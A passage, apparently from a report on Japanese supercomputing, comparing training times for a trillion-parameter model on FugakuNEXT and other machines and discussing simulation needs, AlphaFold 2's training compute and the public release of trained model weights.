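| FugakuNEXT, if it meets its target | About 14,000 | 10 hours | 3 weeks |
| xAI's cluster in July 2025 | About 230,000 | 6 hours | 2 weeks |

Japan's present machines are too small for the trillion-parameter model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which considerably reduces the computing needed, but developers add to it by training many trial versions before the final one. FugakuNEXT could complete the final run in three weeks if RIKEN dedicated the whole machine to it, but no one else could use the machine during that time.

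Some simulations, such as a global climate model fine enough to show individual storms, also need a very large machine. The model's parts exchange data at every step, so researchers can't split the work among distant centres. An AI cluster like Noetra's would suit many such simulations poorly because they need double-precision arithmetic.

Most of the projects in the previous section need far less computing than this. The enzyme team's simulations, for example, could run at several small centres. Some famous results also took little computing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that transformed protein research, for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Together, those cores have roughly the same peak speed as eight H100s. But the team needed much more computing for its earlier experiments.

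Scientists can also benefit from a large cluster without using it, if its owner publishes the trained model. Noetra plans to release its models in stages, and NVIDIA wrote that the trained parameters would be widely available to Japanese developers and companies. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes. An eight-GPU node like those in Lux has more than four times that much memory, so a university centre could run such a model on a single computer.
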